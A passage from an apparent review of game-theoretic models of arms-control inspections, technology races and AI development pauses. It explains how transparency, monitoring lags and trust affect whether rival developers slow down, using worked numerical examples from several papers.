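Now suppose that B never admits inspectors and starts a programme only half the time. A then puts the chance that B is armed at 40 per cent, and only the 38 per cent of leaders who would gain more than 1.2 from attacking an unarmed B take the risk. B has no reason to change its behaviour if the programme costs 38 per cent of what it would add, on average, to B's defence in a war. Doubt now provides some of the deterrence that weapons would have provided, and the chance that B acquires them falls from 80 to 40 per cent.

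With these numbers, every type of leader in A prefers the ambiguity, even the opportunists, who have to decide without knowing whether B is armed. B may not gain, because A attacks 38 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent under full disclosure. Attacks are more frequent because some leaders mistakenly attack an armed B when visible weapons would have deterred them.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a B with weapons has a reason not to show them, because a voluntary display makes A more likely to attack. They assume a small chance that B is a "crazy" type that might share its weapons with terrorists. That type gains most from keeping its weapons in peacetime, so A takes a voluntary display as a sign that B is crazy.

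Ambiguity helps A only when weapons are moderately expensive. If they cost so much that B would not build them even in full view, the conventional case for inspections is correct. If they are cheap, B will probably build them anyway, and opportunists would rather know. In part of the moderate range, A can usefully say what it wants. Opportunists demand inspections, while doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, since neither needs to know whether B is armed and both would prefer that it wasn't. As in the same economists' 2004 model, the two extreme types send the same message and the middle type sends a tougher one. If hawks are too common relative to doves, the conciliatory message doesn't reassure B and the arrangement collapses.

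States may create this kind of uncertainty even if they start with no secrets. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008), two states build up their forces and then bargain in a crisis. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. A simple case shows why a state might not arm predictably. Suppose one state makes an offer without seeing the other's forces. If it expects the other to be strong, it makes a generous offer, which the other could have accepted without spending money on arms. If it expects the other to be weak, it offers little, and the other does better to arm and fight. So the second state arms some of the time, and the first sometimes makes a low offer to a strong opponent.

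Other theorists expect transparency to keep the peace. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs, in which they argue that if a state's decision to invest in weapons is perfectly visible, its adversaries' threat of preventive war deters it from investing. The two results are compatible because each depends on what happens to a state that stays unarmed. Debs and Monteiro's argument holds if restraint keeps that state safe. In Baliga and Sjöström's example, half of A's possible leaders attack an unarmed B, so visible restraint is dangerous.

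### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors in because inspectors also learn things that would help an enemy. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the main obstacle to arms control, they reason, since inspections could remove it.

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows when no level of inspection works. Suppose that if B cheats, inspectors catch it with probability *q* before its new weapons are ready. Compared with keeping the deal, B gains 6 if it cheats successfully and loses 4 if caught. B keeps the deal if 4*q* ≥ 6(1 − *q*), so *q* must be at least 0.6. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

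But the harder the inspectors look, the more A learns about B's bases and defences. Suppose A could gain 4*q* by using this knowledge to attack or to arm more effectively, and keeping the deal is worth 3 to it. A keeps the deal if 4*q* ≤ 3, so the security requirement is that *q* is at most 0.75. Any level of inspection between 0.6 and 0.75 satisfies both requirements.

If the knowledge were worth 6*q* to A, the upper limit would fall to 0.5, and every inspection thorough enough to deter B would also tempt A to break the deal. In general, let *G* be B's gain from successful cheating, *L* its loss if caught, *D* the value of the deal to A and *Eq* what A could gain from the inspectors' knowledge. A workable level exists only if

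*G*/(*G* + *L*) ≤ *D*/*E*.

If inspectors learned nothing except whether B was cheating, *E* would be zero and some level of inspection would always work, however tempting cheating was. If A's own spies and satellites already detected 60 per cent of violations, the two sides would not need inspectors. Both conclusions also hold in the full model, where B can expel the inspectors before it arms. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

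The trade-off is mildest when the items being restricted are large, slow to build and kept apart from other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Verifying the first requires visits to a few big plants, while verifying the second might require visits to many military bases, since weapons work is quick, small in scale and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing.

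They test the argument on three sets of rivalries:

- Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, which could draw quickly on conscripts and civilian factories. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would show how far its stocks had run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.
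- In the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded as SALT I, after satellites had improved each side's view of the other. Mobile intermediate-range missiles could evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided that it could not accept its own proposal. The 1987 treaty on these missiles relied on narrower inspections, and American negotiators had devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.
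- Iraq blocked inspectors mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

These rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The naval and missile cases are the most persuasive, because the same governments agreed to limits where the trade-off was mild and rejected them where it was severe.

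Iraq is harder to interpret. Later investigators attributed Saddam's resistance to a wish to look armed, an explanation close to Baliga and Sjöström's, but Coe and Vaynman think this is wrong. The pattern of blocked sites supports Coe and Vaynman, while his refusal to remove all doubt supports Baliga and Sjöström, and he may have had both motives. The motive matters for the design of inspections. A neutral inspector who reports only on weapons could solve the problem if a state is hiding its leader's security arrangements, but not if it is hiding the fact that it has no weapons, because an honest report would reveal this.

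### When rivals learn who is ahead

In a race to build a new technology, what each side knows about its rival's strength also affects how carefully it works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. The teams cannot agree to stop, so the closest they can come to restraint is giving up speed for safety.

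A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term *e* is the enmity between teams. When it equals 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, and each knows only its own capability, each does best to set its safety at half that capability. A rival that follows this rule has a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a team with capability *x* and safety *s* wins with probability *x* − *s*. Its average payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is half of *x*. A team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. Weak teams take the largest risks because they would otherwise have no chance of winning.

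If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. A leader that is 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe, but in three quarters of pairs the gap is smaller than that.

In the third condition, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

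| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the safest condition is the one where teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and it might sacrifice safety in a race it would have won anyway. This condition has little practical use, though, because a developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own systems by testing them. Comparing the last two columns is more useful, and their ranking changes from one row to the other.

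Disclosure does harm in the first row because two strong teams may discover that they are close. With private information, a winner takes big risks only if it is weak, in which case the other team is weak too. With public information, it takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. The difference in risk grows as capability becomes more important. If capabilities run from 0 to 10 and enmity is still 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with private information and 9.7 per cent with public.

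In the second row, differences in capability are small compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners, so nearly every team cuts corners when capabilities are private. Disclosure lets some laggards see that they would have to take a large risk to overtake the leader. With lower enmity, they would rather let the leader win safely.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but not always. With private information and an enmity of 0.5, five teams are riskier than two when the capability range is below about 3.8. Above that, five teams are safer because the winner is less likely to be weak.

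### How much a small lead is worth

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the best score always wins, although research often depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker performer win sometimes. If one state is ahead by *g* in capability minus safety, it wins with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−*mg*</sup>).

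The parameter *m* is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 5, 73 per cent when it is 10 and over 99 per cent when it is 50.

With private information, states again choose more safety the more capable they are. With public information, the gap between them decides. Two equally capable states that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2/(*mη*), up to a maximum of 1, where *η* is enmity. Solving the model's equations for an enmity of 0.9 gives the chance of disaster when both capabilities are public:

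| Leader's advantage in capability | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

Disclosure can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on what it reveals. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the average risk over all possible pairs of rivals with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Private information is the riskiest condition when decisiveness is below 6, and public information is the riskiest when it is above 6. As decisiveness falls, evenly matched rivals that know each other's strength quickly become more careful, because cutting corners gains each of them less. Weak states that don't know their rivals' strength respond more slowly.

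In this example, secrecy has little benefit when decisiveness is infinite. The model then becomes Armstrong and colleagues' version, whose formulas put the chance of disaster at 49 per cent whether capabilities are secret or disclosed. If capabilities can range up to 2.5 instead of 1.44, secrecy is clearly better at infinite decisiveness, with a 19 per cent chance of disaster compared with 32 per cent under disclosure. To choose between secrecy and disclosure, a policymaker would need to know decisiveness, enmity and the spread of capabilities, and could measure none of them well.

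Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap between rivals and public or private information. Their best-known example is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up. Because he never proved it, the Americans thought they were behind in a race they could still win, and built faster. By 1961 the Americans knew that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

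By 1965, however, the United States had more than 1,000. Most of the build-up came after it learned it was ahead, so the mistake cannot explain most of it. The case is also more about the number of weapons than the safety of developing them.

The atomic bomb fits the idea of decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily and accepted more risk. But it also entered the war in those years, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and we can't separate their effects in this case.

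### Give up, gamble or catch up

The models disagree about disclosure largely because they differ in what a player can do when it learns it is behind. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state that others know to be weak tries to arm, because weakness invites attack. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between great powers, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But when enmity is high, a larger gap can increase the danger, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

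In their model, laggards cannot leave the race. They are said to compete less when the gap is large, but the equations show that they can still choose much less safety than the leader. With a decisiveness of 10, an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.99 and the laggard only 0.21. The overall danger is low because the laggard wins only one race in ten. If enmity were 0.5, the laggard would choose 0.6, since it would have more to lose by spoiling the leader's success.

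Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to cases where a losing project can also cause a disaster, for example during a test. They find that the danger rises in every information condition. The laggard's risk-taking now adds to the danger even when the laggard loses, and each state cares less about its own safety because it controls only part of the risk. This version seems closer to AI, where the second developer to build a dangerous system would probably still use it.

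### Unreleased AI models

AI developers test and use new systems internally before releasing them, so a product shows only the minimum that its developer is capable of. Rivals can compare each other's products on public tests, but they have to guess how capable the unreleased systems are. Both information conditions therefore apply at once, one to released models and the other to unreleased ones.

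Outsiders who have to guess how good a developer's unreleased models are can miss a lead that matters. Suppose two developers have equally good products, and each has an unreleased model that is zero to six months ahead of its product, with every gap in that range equally likely. In a quarter of such pairs, one developer is more than three months ahead of the other, and outsiders can't tell which one.

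A developer that suspects that its rival has much more in reserve is in the position of the United States in 1957. Proof that the reserve was small might reassure it, but if the proof also showed that the two were level, each might cut corners to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness and enmity. Decisiveness is high if more computing power reliably produces a better system, and lower if progress depends on lucky discoveries. Enmity is lower between developers that would share in each other's success than between governments that expect the winner to dominate them.

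The gap also makes a slowdown hard to recognize. A developer with six months of unreleased improvements could stop all capability research today and still launch better products for months, and its rivals could conclude that it was cheating. Product delays wouldn't reliably show that research had slowed either, so rivals would need evidence about internal work. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is likely to be severe there, because the machines that an inspector would want to examine may also hold the company's methods, model weights (the numbers that a trained system runs on) and customers' data.

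The missile sensor is a precedent for checking a developer's computing use without exposing its methods. Confidentiality cannot solve the problem that Baliga and Sjöström identify, which is that an honest account of a developer's capabilities might show that it is far behind. That could drive away investors or, if the developer is a state, invite coercion. A device that reported only whether a training run exceeded an agreed limit would avoid this problem too, because developers could prove that they were below a common limit without revealing how they rank.

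For the same reason, the order of disclosure and agreement matters. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about disclosure applies to teams that are still free to race on what they learn, and they acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. Rivals that compare their strength before agreeing on limits may discover that a little more effort would put either of them ahead. That discovery is much less dangerous if the limits and the means of checking them are already in place.

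## Theory: AI slowdown when stopping is hard to see

In the technology races described so far, a developer chooses how carefully to work but can't stop. Several models from 2026 let it stop or slow down. Most of them also follow the race over time, so a developer can respond to its rival, but only after finding out what the rival has done.

### A moratorium with no secrets

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a baseline in which neither side hides anything. Two states each choose once between pausing work on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything) and racing to build it. A state that races gains speed on one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it built. If the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1 and losing to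 a safe winner is worth 0. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*.

For two equally capable states, when luck plays only a small part in who wins, the formulas give thresholds for *C* of 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between the two thresholds they are in an assurance game, and only there does trust matter. If one state is far enough ahead to win an even contest 88 per cent of the time, there is also a range of *C*, from about 1.4 to 3.6, where the leader pauses and the other state races.

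Doubling the role of luck lowers the two thresholds for equal states to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret this as the effect of doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula, the luck parameter only determines how much a sprint improves a state's chance of winning, much like decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. The open letters, polls and new safety institutes they cite show growing concern but can't establish which range governments are in.

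### Why a visible stop can end a race

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop for good. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Until both have stopped, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster might strike, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. In effect, disaster strikes when that technology crosses a threshold that nobody knows beforehand.

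A firm whose rival has stopped will carry on as long as its profit would grow faster than the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling for the technology as the first point at which the hazard is at least as high as the rate at which a firm's profit would grow if it pulled ahead of an equal rival that had stopped. They prove that if firms see each other's stops immediately, neither goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium. A firm left racing alone at that point would want to stop, so either firm can end the race by stopping first, knowing that its rival will see this and follow. They also define a floor, which is how far a firm would go if its rival had never started.

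The ceiling can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for market share. If time is measured in years, a firm's progress increases the value of the prize at a rate of 0.3 a year, and winning share from an equal rival adds another 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially, reaching the ceiling of 0.8 after about three and a half years. In the calculated equilibrium, both firms stop at that point. By then, there is a 78 per cent chance that the disaster has already happened.

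If the firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, about one year in, because neither wins share from the other when both advance. The chance of disaster would then be 22 per cent. When each firm can only see whether its rival has stopped, the race still ends, but much later than either would like.

### When news of the stop is slow

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, it has the same chance of arriving each day. The news proves that the rival has stopped, but a firm that has heard nothing can't be sure its rival is still advancing. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing.

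Their main example begins at a point where each firm would rather stop if the other does. With a year as the unit again, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α* of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *β* of 0.25. The hazard *λ* is 1, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing, and the discount rate *r* is 0.1. In multiples of a firm's current annual profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

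- both stop now: 10
- both race until the disaster: 1.18
- the firm stops and its rival never does: 0.74

Let *ω* be the rate at which news arrives, so that the average delay is 1/*ω* years. Stopping first, against a rival that will follow when it hears, is worth

0.74 + 9.26*ω*/(*ω* + 1.35).

This is more than 1.18 if the average delay is under 15 years. With a longer delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are still equilibria in which both stop. In general, the limit on the delay is (*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*). Firms can tolerate very slow news in this example because the race is nearly hopeless for them, so even a distant prospect of ending the race is worth having. Less patient firms need faster news. With a discount rate of 0.3, the limit would be five years.

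When news is faster than the limit, two firms that know each other to be rational will stop in every equilibrium of this example. But each would prefer the other to stop first, because the second to stop gains a lead before the news arrives. Each may therefore keep going, waiting for the other to stop, after both want the race to end. Faster news shrinks the lead and gives them less reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper bound on how far past the ceiling the firms go on average, but it is loose. When news takes a week to arrive on average, the bound is about five months in this example.

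### A rival that might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh use "trust" to mean the probability that the rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. Their rational firm resembles a trustworthy type, since in this example it wants to stop if its rival does. The other type doesn't weigh gains against losses. A developer that thought the danger was imaginary might behave the same way.

A firm can stop in two ways. It can stop on a date when a rational rival is expected to stop too, or it can stop first and wait for the news to reach its rival. Suppose it thinks the rival is only 8.3 per cent likely to be rational. Its choices are worth:

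| Average delay | Stop together on the date | Let the date pass and wait for news | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

The firm does best to stop on the date if the delay is four years, but to wait if it is one year. If its rival stops, the firm will probably hear fairly soon and can stop then, and if its rival never stops, the firm hasn't fallen behind. A rational rival reasons the same way, so neither stops on the date. Neither will stop first either, because stopping first is worth 1.07 and racing is worth 1.18. With a six-month delay, stopping first is barely better than racing.

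At this level of trust, better detection therefore makes things worse at first. The joint stop is possible when the average delay is longer than 2.3 years. When the delay is between just under seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With a shorter delay, stopping is possible again, but one firm has to lead and the other follow.

(Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers, although their discount rate is below the minimum that they state for the example. The formulas still give finite values. A discount rate of 0.3 meets their condition and produces the same pattern for a firm with 20 per cent trust, which finds neither way of stopping worthwhile at delays between 1.8 years and about six months.)

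The level of trust determines which outcomes are possible. With a two-year delay and the original numbers, there are three zones:

- Below 8.7 per cent, rational firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 8.7 and 17 per cent, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 17 per cent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust rises. The chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 40 per cent when trust is 25 per cent, and at most 4 per cent when trust is 50 per cent.

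These thresholds look surprisingly low, and the tolerable delay was so long, because a firm that expects racing to end in disaster will accept poor odds of avoiding it. The figures for the highest zone cover only pairs in which both firms are rational. When trust is 50 per cent, three pairs in four contain at least one firm that never stops, and those pairs end in disaster whatever the other firm does.

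### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping removes the danger and that nobody can restart. Fudenberg and Koh discuss relaxing both assumptions. If existing systems stay dangerous after development ends, the danger's growth rate, not its size, restrains firms, so a severe but constant hazard stops nobody. A higher background danger even prolongs the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect. In the market-share example, there would no longer be any ceiling.

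Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, build a different model around these possibilities. Each firm chooses a speed from zero to one and can change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed, *g*. There is a hazard only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle, so the hazard continues during a pause until safety catches up. Restraint in this model means advancing exactly as fast as safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

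Suppose that a unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, a unit of its rival's lowers it at a rate of 1, the discount rate is 3, and safety advances at speed 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant *h* whenever capability is above the safety threshold. (A discount rate of 3 makes sense if the time unit is long. For a firm that discounts at a rate of 30 per cent a year, the unit is ten years, and an *h* of 0.6 is a hazard of 6 per cent a year.)

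If two level firms pace together, their profits grow at 0.5 and they discount at 3, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, profits grow at 1 but the hazard adds to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(2 + *h*). Pacing is at least as good once *h* reaches 0.5. There are again three regions:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a level start is not.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria.
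- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

The lower boundary is the growth that both firms give up by slowing together. The upper boundary is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing alone, which is larger because its rival keeps advancing. Above the upper boundary, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, because the leader alone creates the danger while it is ahead. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The same boundaries then apply to the effective hazard.

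The middle region closely resembles the assurance game. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader slows down while its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it makes racing the better reply to a rival that never slows. If the rival slowed too once it caught up, the leader would do better by slowing down.

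Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patience all favour pacing, while a late start works against it. Once capability is too far above the threshold, the firms lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, so in the pacing equilibrium they race forever instead. On the ten-year scale, level firms reach that point when they are about seven months of full-speed progress above the threshold if the hazard is 0.9, but only about two months if it is 0.6.

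### How long can progress stay hidden?

This assumes that each firm always sees how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a model internally and releasing it. Until it is released, a model earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the other firm. In the equilibrium they construct, each firm paces until it sees its rival ahead of schedule, and then races forever.

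A firm that cheats races at full speed from the start. While its rival is still pacing, its profit grows at 2 − 0.5. After the rival finds out and races too, it grows at 2 − 1. But the rival can't catch up, because both now move at top speed, so the cheat keeps a permanent lead of 0.5*L*. Counting from the first release that reflects the cheating, its payoff is

*B*(*L*) = 1/(1.5 + *h*) − 0.5e<sup>−(1.5 + *h*)*L*</sup>/[(1.5 + *h*)(2 + *h*)].

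When *L* is zero this equals 1/(2 + *h*), the value of an ordinary race, and it rises with the lag. Pacing survives as long as *B*(*L*) is no greater than 0.4. Setting the two equal gives the longest tolerable lag:

*L*\* = −ln[0.8(2 + *h*)(1 − *h*)]/(1.5 + *h*).

| Hazard, *h* | Longest lag that allows pacing | The same lag if a unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing is impossible | Pacing is impossible |
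| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 10.5 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any lag |

Openness about unreleased models affects whether firms slow down only at the intermediate hazard levels in the table. If the hazard is low, firms race even when they can see everything their rivals are doing. If it is high enough, a firm would slow down even if it never expected to catch a rival cheating. In between, a modest increase in the estimated danger raises the delay in detecting cheating that a firm can tolerate from months to years.

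Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators work inside them, which some developers have pledged to do. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that unreleased models are harmless, which probably understates how much such evaluators could contribute. A developer can use an unreleased model internally, where it might cause an accident or speed up research. If the danger began as soon as a cheating firm started racing, cheating would be less attractive, but everyone else would be exposed to the danger before they knew about the cheating.

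### When one firm isn't worried

Both papers assume that the firms agree about the hazard. If one firm instead puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the sceptical firm expects 0.42 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races. The worried firm, which started level with its rival, then does best to race too. The rival now determines how far capability exceeds the safety threshold, so slowing down would reduce the worried firm's profit without making anyone safer.

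The worried firm may not know whether its rival is also worried or is a sceptic. Suppose it paces until it sees the rival racing. With a lag of 0.1, or one year on the ten-year scale, it gains 0.040 by doing this if the rival is also worried, and loses 0.029 if the rival is a sceptic. It therefore does better by pacing only if its trust, the probability it gives to the rival being worried, is above a threshold. As in the one-round games, the threshold is *w*/(*w* + *b*), which here is 0.029/(0.029 + 0.040), or 42 per cent. It is 25 per cent with a lag of six months and 77 per cent with a lag of three years.

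As the lag approaches zero, so does the amount of trust the firm needs. Faster detection always helps in this case because a firm that has slowed down for a sceptic can speed up again as soon as it finds out. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news did harm only because stopping was permanent. A pause with a clear right to resume may therefore be easier to begin than a permanent halt, at least when each side can quickly see what the other is doing.

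Private beliefs of this kind are uncommon in recent formal models of AI development. Roussel and colleagues list them as a possible extension. Patell and Guest give one side a private type, but their model is not about a slowdown.

### Unequal rivals and shrinking response times

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's papers have the same abilities and prospects. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) instead studies a leader and a follower. The follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted, because it progresses mostly by copying and has less left to copy as the gap closes. Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover that the follower is cheating on a pause and to restart.

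The window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Computing power keeps growing (Gan assumes it doubles every six months), so the later a follower secretly restarts, the less time it needs to catch up. The window falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it breaks out without an effective response, and 1 in an open race. To deter a breakout, monitoring has to expose it within the window with a probability of at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32 per cent. At that rate, about two breakouts in three would still succeed, but on average a country would do no better by cheating than by keeping the agreement.

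A shorter window requires more monitoring, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the assumed price, the required spending reaches that limit when the window is 6.9 months long, in month 19 of the pause. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly month 32, and doubling it rules out any agreement. The follower catches up sooner when the rivals are closer. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take more monitoring than either country would pay for.

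The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The price of monitoring leaves out what inspectors might reveal to an enemy, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive in itself, although in the calibration a leader that ignored a breakout and waited out a full 36-month pause would still be the first to reach the most advanced level of AI. Even so, the problem of a shrinking window arises in any pause that stops research but lets computing power grow, whatever the exact numbers.

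Adding rivals can also raise the trust a firm needs in each one. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for the ceiling extends to any number of firms if all of them see every stop immediately. But if one firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster, a firm has to trust all its rivals at once. In *Racing to Ruin*, with a six-month delay, a firm needs to think a single rival about 8 per cent likely to be rational before it will stop first. With five rivals, it would need to think each about 60 per cent likely to be rational, since 0.6<sup>5</sup> is about 0.08. This estimate is rough because extra rivals would also change the payoffs.

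### If profit isn't the motive

In these models, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Other motives could make it harder. A developer that believes the world will be safer if it wins might see a rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster, and would then have little reason to slow down for a rival it distrusts.

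*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gets nearly everything, and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. A greater risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy a system early even though they expect to lose by it. This makes sense if the catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys first, because its size then doesn't affect whether a player prefers to go first. In Fudenberg and Koh's models the danger does affect the choice, because a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too, which reduces the danger they share. The same paper finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential.

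### When does transparency help?

Armstrong and colleagues found that telling rivals how capable they are can make a race more dangerous, and Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about who is ahead to make a moratorium easier. But Fudenberg and Koh, in their September paper, favour disclosure. These results are compatible because "transparency" covers several kinds of information.

| What becomes easier to see | Model | Effect |
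|---|---|---|
| How capable each rival is | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Raises or lowers the danger, depending on enmity, decisiveness and how close the rivals are |
| That a rival has stopped for good | Fudenberg and Koh, July | Ends a race between firms known to be rational; when trust is low, can first prevent stopping and then restore it |
| A rival's unreleased progress | Fudenberg and Koh, September | Makes pacing possible at intermediate hazards |
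| A secret restart during a pause | Gan | Sustains the agreement until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth |
| A rival's AI research | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Slows development, but makes the final stage less stable |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams have no later round in which to punish anyone, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by taking fewer precautions. In the September model, disclosure reveals whether a firm has kept to the common speed, so its rival can respond before the cheat has built up much of a lead. Disclosure can't reveal a tempting opportunity to overtake, because the firms already know that they are level.

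The same evidence would show real developers both whether a rival is keeping to a limit and where it ranks. An evaluator's report on a company's internal progress could therefore sustain a slowdown or, if the limit is weak, set off a sprint.

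## Experiments: do people reassure and trust as the models say?

Most of the models assume that players draw the right conclusions from what they see and expect others to do the same. Experimenters can test this because they set the payoffs and types, so they know when a player has misjudged its rival. But they can't recreate what a government or a company's board has at stake.

### Kydd's opening round in the laboratory

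Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each session, participants played between 24 and 43 games with randomly chosen partners. The main round paid:

| Outcome for a player | Trustworthy type | Aggressive type |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| It races, the rival restrains | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both race | $0.33 | $0.33 |
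| It restrains, the rival races | $0 | $0 |

If this round were played alone, the trust threshold would be 0.5. The experimenters told players their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Opening-round payoffs were the main-round payoffs multiplied by a weight between 0.2 and 2. After the opening round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize, and said how sure they were.

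The model predicts different behaviour in the opening round depending on trust and on the weight:

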